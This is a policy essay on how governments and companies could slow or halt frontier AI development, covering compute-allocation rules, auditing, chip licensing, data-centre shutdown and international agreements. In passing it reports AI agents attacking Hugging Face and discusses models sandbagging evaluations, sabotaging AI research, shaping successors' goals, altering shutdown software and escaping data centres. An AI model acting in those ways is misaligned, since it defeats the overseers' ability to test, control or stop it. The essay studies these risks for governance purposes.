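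The companies paused separately, though. Anthropic paused its riskier training after finding its own problems, and it chose a different scope and length from OpenAI's. The two summer pauses may have overlapped, but neither depended on the other. When Anthropic postponed pretraining in November, OpenAI had been training again since 1 October. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, responded to Amodei's call without endorsing it, arguing that companies already have a strong reason to fix unsafe models because customers won't buy them.

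Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped deployment for long, either. Under the 2023 plan, a failed test would have halted the release of similar models until they met the safety standard. Both companies released new models in the first days of September. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the two pauses, argues that Anthropic had probably finished training its model well before then. That would reasonably excuse the release if the pause was aimed at training, but not if it was aimed at dangerous models.

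OpenAI later complained about the problem the plan was meant to solve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's proposals for common standards, says the company paused, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Its rivals could have made a similar complaint in October, because they had not yet heard that OpenAI had resumed training.

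Alaga and Schuett proposed a shared auditor that would warn AI companies when one of them failed a test. METR is now close to filling that role. It has reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices. It would also need permission to tell one company about another's failed test, and a promise from each to stop if warned.

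## Legal limits on how companies use their computing power

A law could remove two obstacles to the voluntary pauses of 2026. Antitrust rules would be much less of a threat, because companies that obey the same law aren't making an agreement with each other, and no company would have to stop while its American rivals carried on. The law could limit what companies do with their chips without restricting the supply or turning any chips off.

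### The letter and the essay

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among them. The letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask it to use those tools yet. OpenAI's statement of support, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, was similarly cautious and placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

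Dario Amodei wanted to start sooner. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

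1. Each company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not propose to halt training.

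The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but may have meant different things by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, while Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's approach would leave the software feedback loop running inside the companies. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

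On 30 November Amodei proposed five rules for Congress to pass. The most relevant, described in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), would create a legal power to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass a set limit without a matching improvement in safeguards. This power could be used to pause particular projects, but Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

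### Serving customers only

The week after the letter, AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, set out four ways for the US government to slow that progress. The group wrote the paper, *How to pace the US frontier*, in less than a week and calls its proposals tentative.

The simplest option is to let companies use their compute only for *external inference*, which means running existing models for outside customers. Any chips they don't need for this would have to sit idle. Nobody could pretrain or post-train a frontier model, so the rule amounts to a pause. The group thinks the government could impose it with little preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until more selective rules are ready.

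Auditors would check that the customers were real and that the company wasn't getting training material from them. Otherwise, a company might pay an outside firm to generate data with the company's model, then buy the data back for use after the pause. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers produce. Engineers could still find more efficient ways to run the existing model. Safety research that needs chips would also stop.

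This option stops new training at whatever stage the companies have reached, but it does nothing about a dangerous model that customers already use. It could even spread such a model more widely, because serving customers would be the only use left for the chips.

### Fixed shares of compute

A less drastic law would set minimum shares of computing power for certain uses, for example 70 per cent for external inference and 25 per cent for safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would have to use 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving 5,000 for capability work, which includes training, experiments and running AI researchers. Some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this would be worth another 5,000 chips, giving capability work the equivalent of about 10,000.

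Safety research is hard to define, and a company knows much more about its own work than a regulator does. The group therefore proposes making the company publish the code and results from its safety chips, with limited exceptions. The company could still use the chips to look for better algorithms, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work.

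Publication might lead researchers to keep the company's best models and code out of their experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less useful. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share to 25 per cent once the system worked.

A limit set as a fixed percentage of compute also becomes looser as a company buys more chips. Suppose that a company with 100,000 chips used 64 per cent of its compute for capability work before the law. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses that percentage as an illustration. If the company's stock grows 2.6 times a year, the 5 per cent that the law permits for capability work will equal the original 64,000 chips after about two years and eight months. To keep the limit equally tight, the government would have to lower the percentage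 repeatedly or set a fixed amount of compute.

The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares based on the measured capabilities of the companies' internal models. This gives a company a reason to make its models do badly in tests. Auditors could try to expose this by training a copy of the model on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appeared.

The shares add most of their delay early on. If an early stage would normally take 12 months and a later, more dangerous one only two, making both take three times as long adds 24 months to the early stage and four to the later one. The group thinks more of the delay should come later, because more capable AI makes haste more dangerous and each extra month of safety research more productive.

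### Older models for AI research

Another option is to limit the software feedback loop directly by barring companies from using an AI for AI research until at least nine months after its training ends. Companies could still train new models and sell them immediately, so the public would get each model before it helped to build its successors. The rule would also delay any opportunity for a new model to sabotage AI research or train the next model to share its goals.

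Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones, though Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes him suggesting that an authority could extend it considerably. The table shows how long one round of the loop would take if each new model had to finish training and then wait before helping with the next. It leaves out research time.

| Wait | Round with a 90-day training run | Round with a 30-day training run |
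|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own trial) | 104 days, 1.2 times as long | 44 days, 1.5 times as long |
| 60 days | 150 days, 1.7 times | 90 days, 3 times |
| 90 days | 180 days, 2 times | 120 days, 4 times |
| 9 months | 360 days, 4 times | 300 days, 10 times |

The wait matters most when training runs are short and AI is improving quickly. This fits the AI Futures Project's own modelling, in which the nine-month rule allows faster progress than fixed shares at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. The rule might also be easier to pass, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect the rule to be only a small burden.

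Auditors would have to look at what an AI was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Writing code for a training run clearly counts, but it is less clear whether fixing a general software tool that the training team also uses does. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them.

Post-training creates another loophole, because a company could update a nine-month-old model with this week's methods and still count it as nine months old. But if every small update made the model count as new, the company might put off security repairs. The law would need to specify how large a change makes a new model.

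### A ceiling on risk

The group would prefer to limit the danger itself, if a government could run such a scheme well. Several outside organisations would get the same access as an employee and estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a ceiling such as 1 per cent a month.

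If every company is exactly at the ceiling and their risks are independent, the total risk is

**1 − (1 − p)^(n × m),**

where p is the monthly risk, n the number of companies and m the number of months. With three companies at 1 per cent for 17 months, this is 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40 per cent. The AI Futures Project uses this as an example of what the US might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, compared with a 75 per cent risk at full speed. It admits that the ceiling is "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1 per cent a month is about 14,000 times that per hour.

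A monthly ceiling on risk doesn't limit the total risk. If safety measures lengthened the dangerous period from 17 months to 30 and the companies stayed at the ceiling, the total would rise to about 60 per cent. To keep it at 40 per cent, the government would have to lower the ceiling to just under 0.6 per cent. So the ceiling has to depend on how long the dangerous period will last, which nobody knows in advance.

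A ceiling on estimated risk can slow companies most in the late stages, when the risk is highest. It can also encourage safer choices. A company that caught its model trying to influence the next model's goals could lower its estimated risk by taking the model out of use. It would also benefit from choosing safer but less efficient designs, which a limit on compute does not encourage.

The main weakness of a ceiling on near-term risk is that it depends on an estimate of that risk. METR has assessed risks at several companies without giving a probability, and assessors who did give one would face heavy pressure from companies to lower it. If the estimates were too low by a factor of three, a company assessed at 1 per cent a month would actually be at 3 per cent, and three such companies would reach a combined risk of almost 80 per cent in 17 months. The ceiling might also leave long-term safety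 research underfunded.

### Verifying what the chips do

All these rules depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this includes rules that don't mention compute. A company could obey the nine-month rule on the chips its auditors see while running its newest model on others. He therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the reports.

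Dean and Larsen set out a method a week later:

1. The company logs every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the person or customer responsible, and the model or data involved.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit, such as the output of one H100, and sorts the jobs. Any work that could make models more capable counts as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.
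3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something other than capability work.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

The auditor checks that the jobs in the database are what the company claims and that the database covers all of the company's chips, including those it rents elsewhere. The first check is harder for some customers, who pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. The auditor can see how much text they generated but can't read it.

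Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried hard to cheat. If this means 6 per cent of all its compute, the method could enforce a large cut in capability work but not the 5 per cent share in the earlier example. For a company with 100,000 chips, the error would be 6,000 chips, more than the 5,000 it may use for capability work.

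Cryptography could eventually provide stronger evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it takes about 72 times as much work per chip as ordinary inference. Proving one reply in a hundred would therefore add about 72 per cent to the computing work of serving customers. Auditors would also learn nothing from it about chips that weren't serving customers.

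A simpler law could delay only large training runs, which are easier to detect. Lifland objects that researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay and could apply them all at once when the government approved the next run. Rivals could also steal the algorithms before then. He prefers to limit the compute used for research as well, which is why his proposal needs the detailed reports.

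In the version on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capability work to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable system, such as the international agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### What existing law allows

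These rules can work only if the law covers what happens inside a company. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them. A law that applies only from release would not cover the period when such a system helps to build its successor.

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

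These powers apply mainly to models on the European market. A developer must also assess the risks that arise from developing its most capable models and protect those models from theft. But the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. The Commission could remove a dangerous model from sale in Europe, but it would have no clear power to stop an American company from training the next one or using it privately.

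California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally escapes human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their internal risk assessments and report serious safety incidents. The law doesn't let the state halt a training run or limit how a company uses its chips.

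The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. At the price used earlier, $3 per GPU-hour, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs that much to run for three hours and 20 minutes. The law could still support better rules. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies include their compute reports in the safety plans they already publish under the law, so that a false report would carry a legal penalty, though a small one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published plans and incident reports and doesn't give regulators the power to stop training.

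In late September 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls. A White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) says the companies will hire an outside auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also promised a timetable for technical controls to keep models from entering other systems unexpectedly. None of these commitments limits the compute a company can use for research.

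OpenAI's first steps under the accord cover training and internal use. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI decides what each assessor needs to see and can ask for confidential evidence to be left out of the published reports.

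The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require a slowdown today but acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses in January and want to pass an AI bill, but Trump could veto it.

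### Cost, China and political abuse

Better AI could lead to new medicines and faster economic growth. A slowdown would delay these benefits, and some people would die waiting for treatments that came a year late. Amodei takes this seriously, having lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. IFP, an American think tank, responds by proposing that the government set thresholds for automated AI research. Companies would have to move resources from the risky work to safety, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI, only if they crossed a threshold. This avoids most of the delay if the danger never appears, but the government has to notice in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

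Companies would lose less than the word "pause" suggests, because every limit except the risk ceiling lets them keep selling their current models, and two make them sell more. OpenAI, which was turning away new subscribers in September, could probably have found customers for at least some of the extra capacity. But an ageing model is harder to sell if a foreign competitor offers a better one.

That competitor would most likely be Chinese. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, said the US was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". If he is right, a year-long American slowdown would put China in the lead.

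But Chinese companies keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models and adopting methods that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US so closely. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead may just give China better models to steal.

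These replies support a time-limited slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could gain about a year at most by acting alone, while Amodei hopes for one or two. Tighter controls on chips might add some time. On 19 November the US government began to require licences for supplying chips to foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI compute through such rentals, but doubts whether the government will enforce the rule.

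Companies could also abuse a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. The risk of abuse is a good reason to let a legislature set the limits and outsiders check them, and Amodei now asks for both.

A government could also abuse its powers, for example by punishing a company whose owner had criticised the president. The risk ceiling is the easiest of the four options to abuse because it depends on judgement, and a company would struggle to prove that an assessor had been biased. Fixed shares of compute are much harder to abuse because they apply equally to every frontier company, and an official who took a bribe to ignore a violation would be easier to catch. But fixed shares add most of their time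 in the early stages, when extra time is least useful, so a government that nobody trusts with a risk ceiling would have to accept a less effective slowdown.

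## Switching off chips and data centres

A company that defies a legal limit, or a thief running stolen chips, will keep computing until someone shuts the chips off. Officials could cut the building's electricity, which is technically easy once they know which building it is. Alternatively, engineers could design chips that stop unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run. This would work even on chips that nobody can find, but so far it exists mostly as designs.

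### Four limits on what a chip can do

A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a feature of a chip or server that reports or limits how people use the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposed the "Compute Pause Button", describes four of these mechanisms that could help impose a pause.

| Mechanism | What it blocks | What it leaves running | Research still needed (2025 estimate) |
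|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap | Training runs above a set amount of compute | Smaller runs and existing models | Several years |
| Offline licensing | All work on a chip once its licence runs out | Chips with unused licences | Under a year, in its weaker form |
| Fixed set | Fast links among more than a set number of chips | Existing models, and training over slow links | Under a year |
| Model locking | Use of a model outside approved chips | Training, and use by the developer | One to five years |

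A FLOP cap needs a tamper-proof case around each chip and a small processor inside that monitors the chip's work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this combination for many kinds of rule. The processor attaches to each intermediate result a digital record of how much computation went into it. Other chips add their own work to the total, and they all stop when the total reaches the limit. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4's training would have stopped just under halfway and Grok 3's after about 3 per cent. A simpler cap that counts each device's work separately is easier to evade, because a company could split Grok 3's run into 35 pieces that each stay within the limit.

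Fixed sets are meant to block training, which normally needs thousands of chips exchanging data quickly. A data centre that could link only 100 chips at a time could still run a finished model, since one copy needs a few dozen chips. Even the block on training is getting weaker. The proposal cites work at Google DeepMind in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

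With model locking, the chips encrypt the weights during training, and nobody can run the model elsewhere without a key from an outside body. This would make a stolen copy useless. But the developer can still use the model on its own locked chips, where the software feedback loop would run.

Offline licensing is the only one of the four that can stop a company from running a model it already has.

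### How a licence runs out

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, set out a simple version of offline licensing:

1. A regulator writes a small file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The owner loads the file, and the chip checks the signature, its own identity number and the licence number.
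3. The chip permanently records that number, so the owner can't use the same licence twice, and starts counting down.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it does no more computing.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. On a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second, it would last just under six days.

To switch off a chip, the regulator only has to stop issuing licences. It doesn't have to send an "off" signal, which might not reach a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. The owner of an offline chip can carry requests and licences in and out on a storage device.

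Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and the regulator staggers renewals so that about one-thirtieth of the chips need a new licence each day. If the regulator stops renewing licences, the average chip stops after 15 days and the last after 30.

A company could do a lot of work in that time. If it moves its most important job onto whichever chips are still running and uses them efficiently, the work it can finish in *t* days, measured in days of the whole cluster, is

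**t − t²/60.**

A training run with ten full days of work left would finish in about 13 days. Two weeks' worth of post-training that began on the day of the refusal would finish in a little over 22 days. In the earlier hypothetical case, inspectors needed only 10 days to shut a project down, so 30-day licences would be slower than sending inspectors, but licences are more useful when nobody knows which building to inspect.

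Shorter licences allow a faster stop but make accidents more likely. The last column of the table assumes that owners renew each licence only when it runs out.

| Licence length | Average chip stops after | Last chip stops after | Chips stopped by a three-day failure of the licensing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 10% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 43% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% |

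Existing chips may not be able to handle very short licences. They would record each used licence in write-once memory, and Petrie guesses that they have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence takes one bit and a chip lasts five years, 30-day licences would need about 60 bits and daily ones about 1,800. Petrie suggests an alternative that takes no permanent memory, in which the chip generates a random number with each request and accepts only a licence that matches it.

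Owners could also save up licences before a pause. If every chip had one spare 30-day licence, the average chip would run for 45 days after the refusal and the last one for 60. A regulator could prevent this by demanding proof that a chip has used its previous licence before issuing another.

### Old chips and new ones

Petrie estimated in April 2024 that chipmakers could add licensing to existing chips within a year by updating the chips' *firmware*, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 already rejects unapproved firmware and prevents owners from going back to an older version. Governments could require the update, or companies could make it a condition of the warranty and future purchases.

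Firmware is vulnerable to anyone who can tamper with the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers licences of this kind very unlikely to be secure against a government, although security cameras around the chips might help. A government can only install those cameras if it already knows where the chips are.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a stronger off-switch for new chips. The design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition, and needs its own licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, then repeat this on thousands of other chips. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's area. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret billion-dollar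 project, and considers a government with its own chip designers a harder case.

This design can't protect chips that already exist, so its value depends on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones. If the total stock grows by a factor *g* and no chips retire, the share with the feature is

**1 − 1/g.**

The table compares the tenfold growth that Barnett and colleagues cite with the slower rate that Epoch AI reported in late 2026.

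| Time since the feature became standard | Tenfold in two years | 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 68% | 62% |
| 2 years | 90% | 85% |
| 3 years | 97% | 94% |

These percentages are only partly reassuring, because the old chips would keep working. If chips with the feature first arrived in January 2027, when the stock may be about 39 million H100-equivalents, all 39 million could still run without a licence two years later. That is enough for 390 training runs of 100,000 chips each. A regulator could switch off 85 per cent of the world's AI compute and still leave a determined project with enough chips. A ban on making chips would stop both the total stock and the licensed share from growing.

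*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also expects a long transition in which much of the world's compute stays outside any such system. In 2024 Petrie thought a version built into the hardware could be ready in two to four years. If chipmakers start in 2027 and take that long, the first such chips will arrive between 2029 and 2031, and such chips won't make up 85 per cent of the stock until 2031 to 2033. Amodei's September warning was about the next 6 to 12 months, so anyone who shares his worry needs a way to stop the chips already in use.

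### What is ready now

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the technology for halting AI. "High" means there are no technological obstacles, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means there is no working prototype or important parts of the idea are still undefined.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Monitoring or restricting work at the data centre | High |
| Regular inspections of data centres | High |
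| Tracking chip shipments through makers and sellers | High |
| Moving AI chips into a few declared data centres | Medium |
| Locating chips through secure hardware | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting work through the chip's hardware | Low |
| Checking that new chips contain the required mechanisms | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

The rating for data centres covers several measures, including outside measurements that reveal what kind of work the chips are doing and limits on connections between chips. The rating is most convincing for the simplest measures, such as disconnecting the power.

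The low rating for locating chips already looks too pessimistic. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described a successful demonstration on H100 chips in September 2025. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message left must come from a chip within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

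*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of 20 mechanisms, found that software for locating chips could be ready soon, but that hardware off-switches, remote disabling and licences enforced by the chip itself all still needed research and development.

American legislation has followed the same order. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers taking advanced chips to China. In early December 2026 it cleared the last major hurdle to inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed that bill. The measure would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or some way for the seller to monitor its inventory. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the authorities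 would learn where a diverted chip was but couldn't turn it off.

Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has wanted an off-switch from the start. Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned to stop chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export rules. The present bill doesn't include that requirement, but Foster says he will propose it in 2027 and that every advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it connects.

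Chipmakers have resisted even requirements to track chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

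On 30 November, Nvidia began requiring companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia had not announced a penalty for refusing to use it. Even 200,000 GPUs would be little more than one per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January count, though one GPU is not always one H100-equivalent.

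The industry objects to remote disabling mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected kill switches because hackers and hostile governments could use them too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a similar argument against compulsory location features. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that chips already send out data about their temperature and power use, so adding a location check changes very little. This is a good answer on tracking, but it doesn't address Reber's objection to kill switches, which, unlike data reporting, can stop a chip from working.

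However, PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* notes that ASML's lithography machines, an important part of the chip supply chain, have a remote off-switch, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Switching off these machines would stop production of new chips but leave existing ones running.

### Cutting power and network links

Inside a data centre, the owner's staff can halt jobs with a command, close the network links or turn off the electricity. Halting jobs is the quickest method and the easiest to reverse, but it depends on software that a dangerous AI might have altered. Closing the links cuts off customers and makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, though a training run inside the building can continue. Cutting the power stops everything, but the weights stay on the disks, so the owner can restart from the last checkpoint. If a model might be trying to escape, staff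 should close the links first so that it can't get out while they turn off the rest.

An outsider who controls only the grid connection can't be sure of stopping a data centre. Owners design these sites to survive a power cut, with batteries that take over immediately and generators that start soon afterwards. A site with two days of fuel can keep its chips running for two more days, or longer if lorries keep delivering diesel. Some sites generate all their own electricity and hardly need the grid. The authorities would also have to send people inside or block the fuel supply.

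Disconnecting a very large site can also damage equipment or cause failures elsewhere, because when a gigawatt of demand disappears at once, power stations produce more electricity than the grid can use. A grid operator would prefer to reduce the demand in stages.

These problems are manageable if someone clearly has the authority to act. The owner does, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own work in 2026 without asking anyone. Governments have less authority. The state and European AI laws give them no clear power to stop training, and the Texas pause of 2026 left existing data centres running.

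A different Texas law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, comes closer to an off-switch. It covers electricity users that need 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid is so short of power that it has to disconnect customers. In such an emergency, ERCOT can also tell sites with large backup generators to reduce their demand or switch to the generators.

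The law is meant to prevent blackouts, so a data centre that switches to its own generators has done what ERCOT asked, even though its chips are still running. A governor who wanted to use the same equipment against a dangerous AI would probably need a separate legal basis, such as general emergency powers or a court order, and the company could challenge it. Sites that connected earlier don't have to install the equipment.

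Texas could fix most of this by adding dangerous AI to the emergencies the law covers and letting orders under it apply to backup power and network links. Officials would also have to decide in advance what counts as dangerous. Disconnection takes a few minutes, but authorising it could take weeks if they haven't agreed on a definition.

### When a dangerous AI is already running

Turning off a data centre doesn't stop a model if other copies are running elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues therefore include emergency measures in their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, for a world in which leaders don't act until AI has caused serious harm. Governments would deal with the emergency first, then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. They might turn off all the chips at first, or allow only work they could verify.

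The first job is to find the machines the AI is using, for example by tracing its internet address. Finding them may be impossible if the AI has spread across a *botnet*, a network of personal computers that an attacker secretly controls. Tools that recognise AI-written text might help, but they may not reveal which computer produced it.

Governments would also try to stop the AI from spreading or gaining resources. It could rent more chips, open financial accounts or earn money on a site for freelance workers, so Barnett and colleagues suggest that such services verify that their customers are human. Security teams could repair weaknesses in other systems before the AI finds them, and publicity campaigns could ask people not to help it. Most of these measures have to be in place before the emergency, since a bank, for example, can't quickly verify all its customers.

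The options are much worse if an AI has left the data centres. Besides cutting off parts of the grid, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into cyber weapons and electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics across a wide area. A pulse strong enough to disable every home computer in a city would probably disable its hospitals too, so a government would have to be very sure that the AI was more dangerous than the pulse.

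They also want fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one part doesn't bring down the rest. These fail-safes are useful even if nobody can turn the AI off, and they would also limit the harm from a mistaken shutdown.

### Misuse and accidents

In a licensing system, anyone who steals the regulator's key can issue unlimited licences, and the off-switch stops working. If someone destroys every copy of the key, no chip can get another licence and the whole stock eventually shuts down. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't unlock all of them.

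Licensing partly answers Reber's objection to kill switches. A stolen licensing key can keep chips running but can't turn them off, because a licence only grants permission. A thief with the key to a remote "off" command could shut down hospitals, banks and rival companies at will. Under licensing, an attacker would have to stop new licences from arriving until the old ones ran out, which would give the victims time to respond, though less than a day if licences were daily.

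The regulator could also refuse licences for political reasons. PauseAI wants a single authority to manage the keys, which would make this easy. Petrie suggests that several regulators share control, and that perhaps two-thirds of them must sign each licence. This protects against a stolen key, but it also lets a minority block licences. If six of nine regulators had to sign, any four could shut down every chip by refusing. Requiring fewer signatures would make such a shutdown harder, but it would also make it easier for a few friendly regulators to keep a dangerous project running during a pause.

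Offline licensing is also hard to target. Petrie's firmware version counts clock cycles, so it can't distinguish a hospital's AI system from a frontier training run. A regulator could refuse licences only for the chips used in training, but the company might move the training to chips meant for serving customers. To prevent this, auditors would have to check how the company used its still-licensed chips.

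*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder option, in which a chip without a licence runs at reduced capacity. That would make an accident less harmful, because an essential service would slow down rather than stop. It would also seriously delay a large training run. But a model that normally needs 30 chips could run at full speed on about 300 chips working at a tenth of their capacity, and any large AI company has far more than 300.

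## International agreements to halt and the time needed to break them

A pause required by American law would not stop Chinese companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to match today's best models, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to build a dangerous system from there.

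In a joint pause, each country could gain a lead by cheating and would expect the other to try. Three proposals handle this problem differently. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would freeze progress towards *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *AI 2040: Plan A*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would let progress continue slowly under joint supervision. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on each country's ability to sabotage the other's projects.

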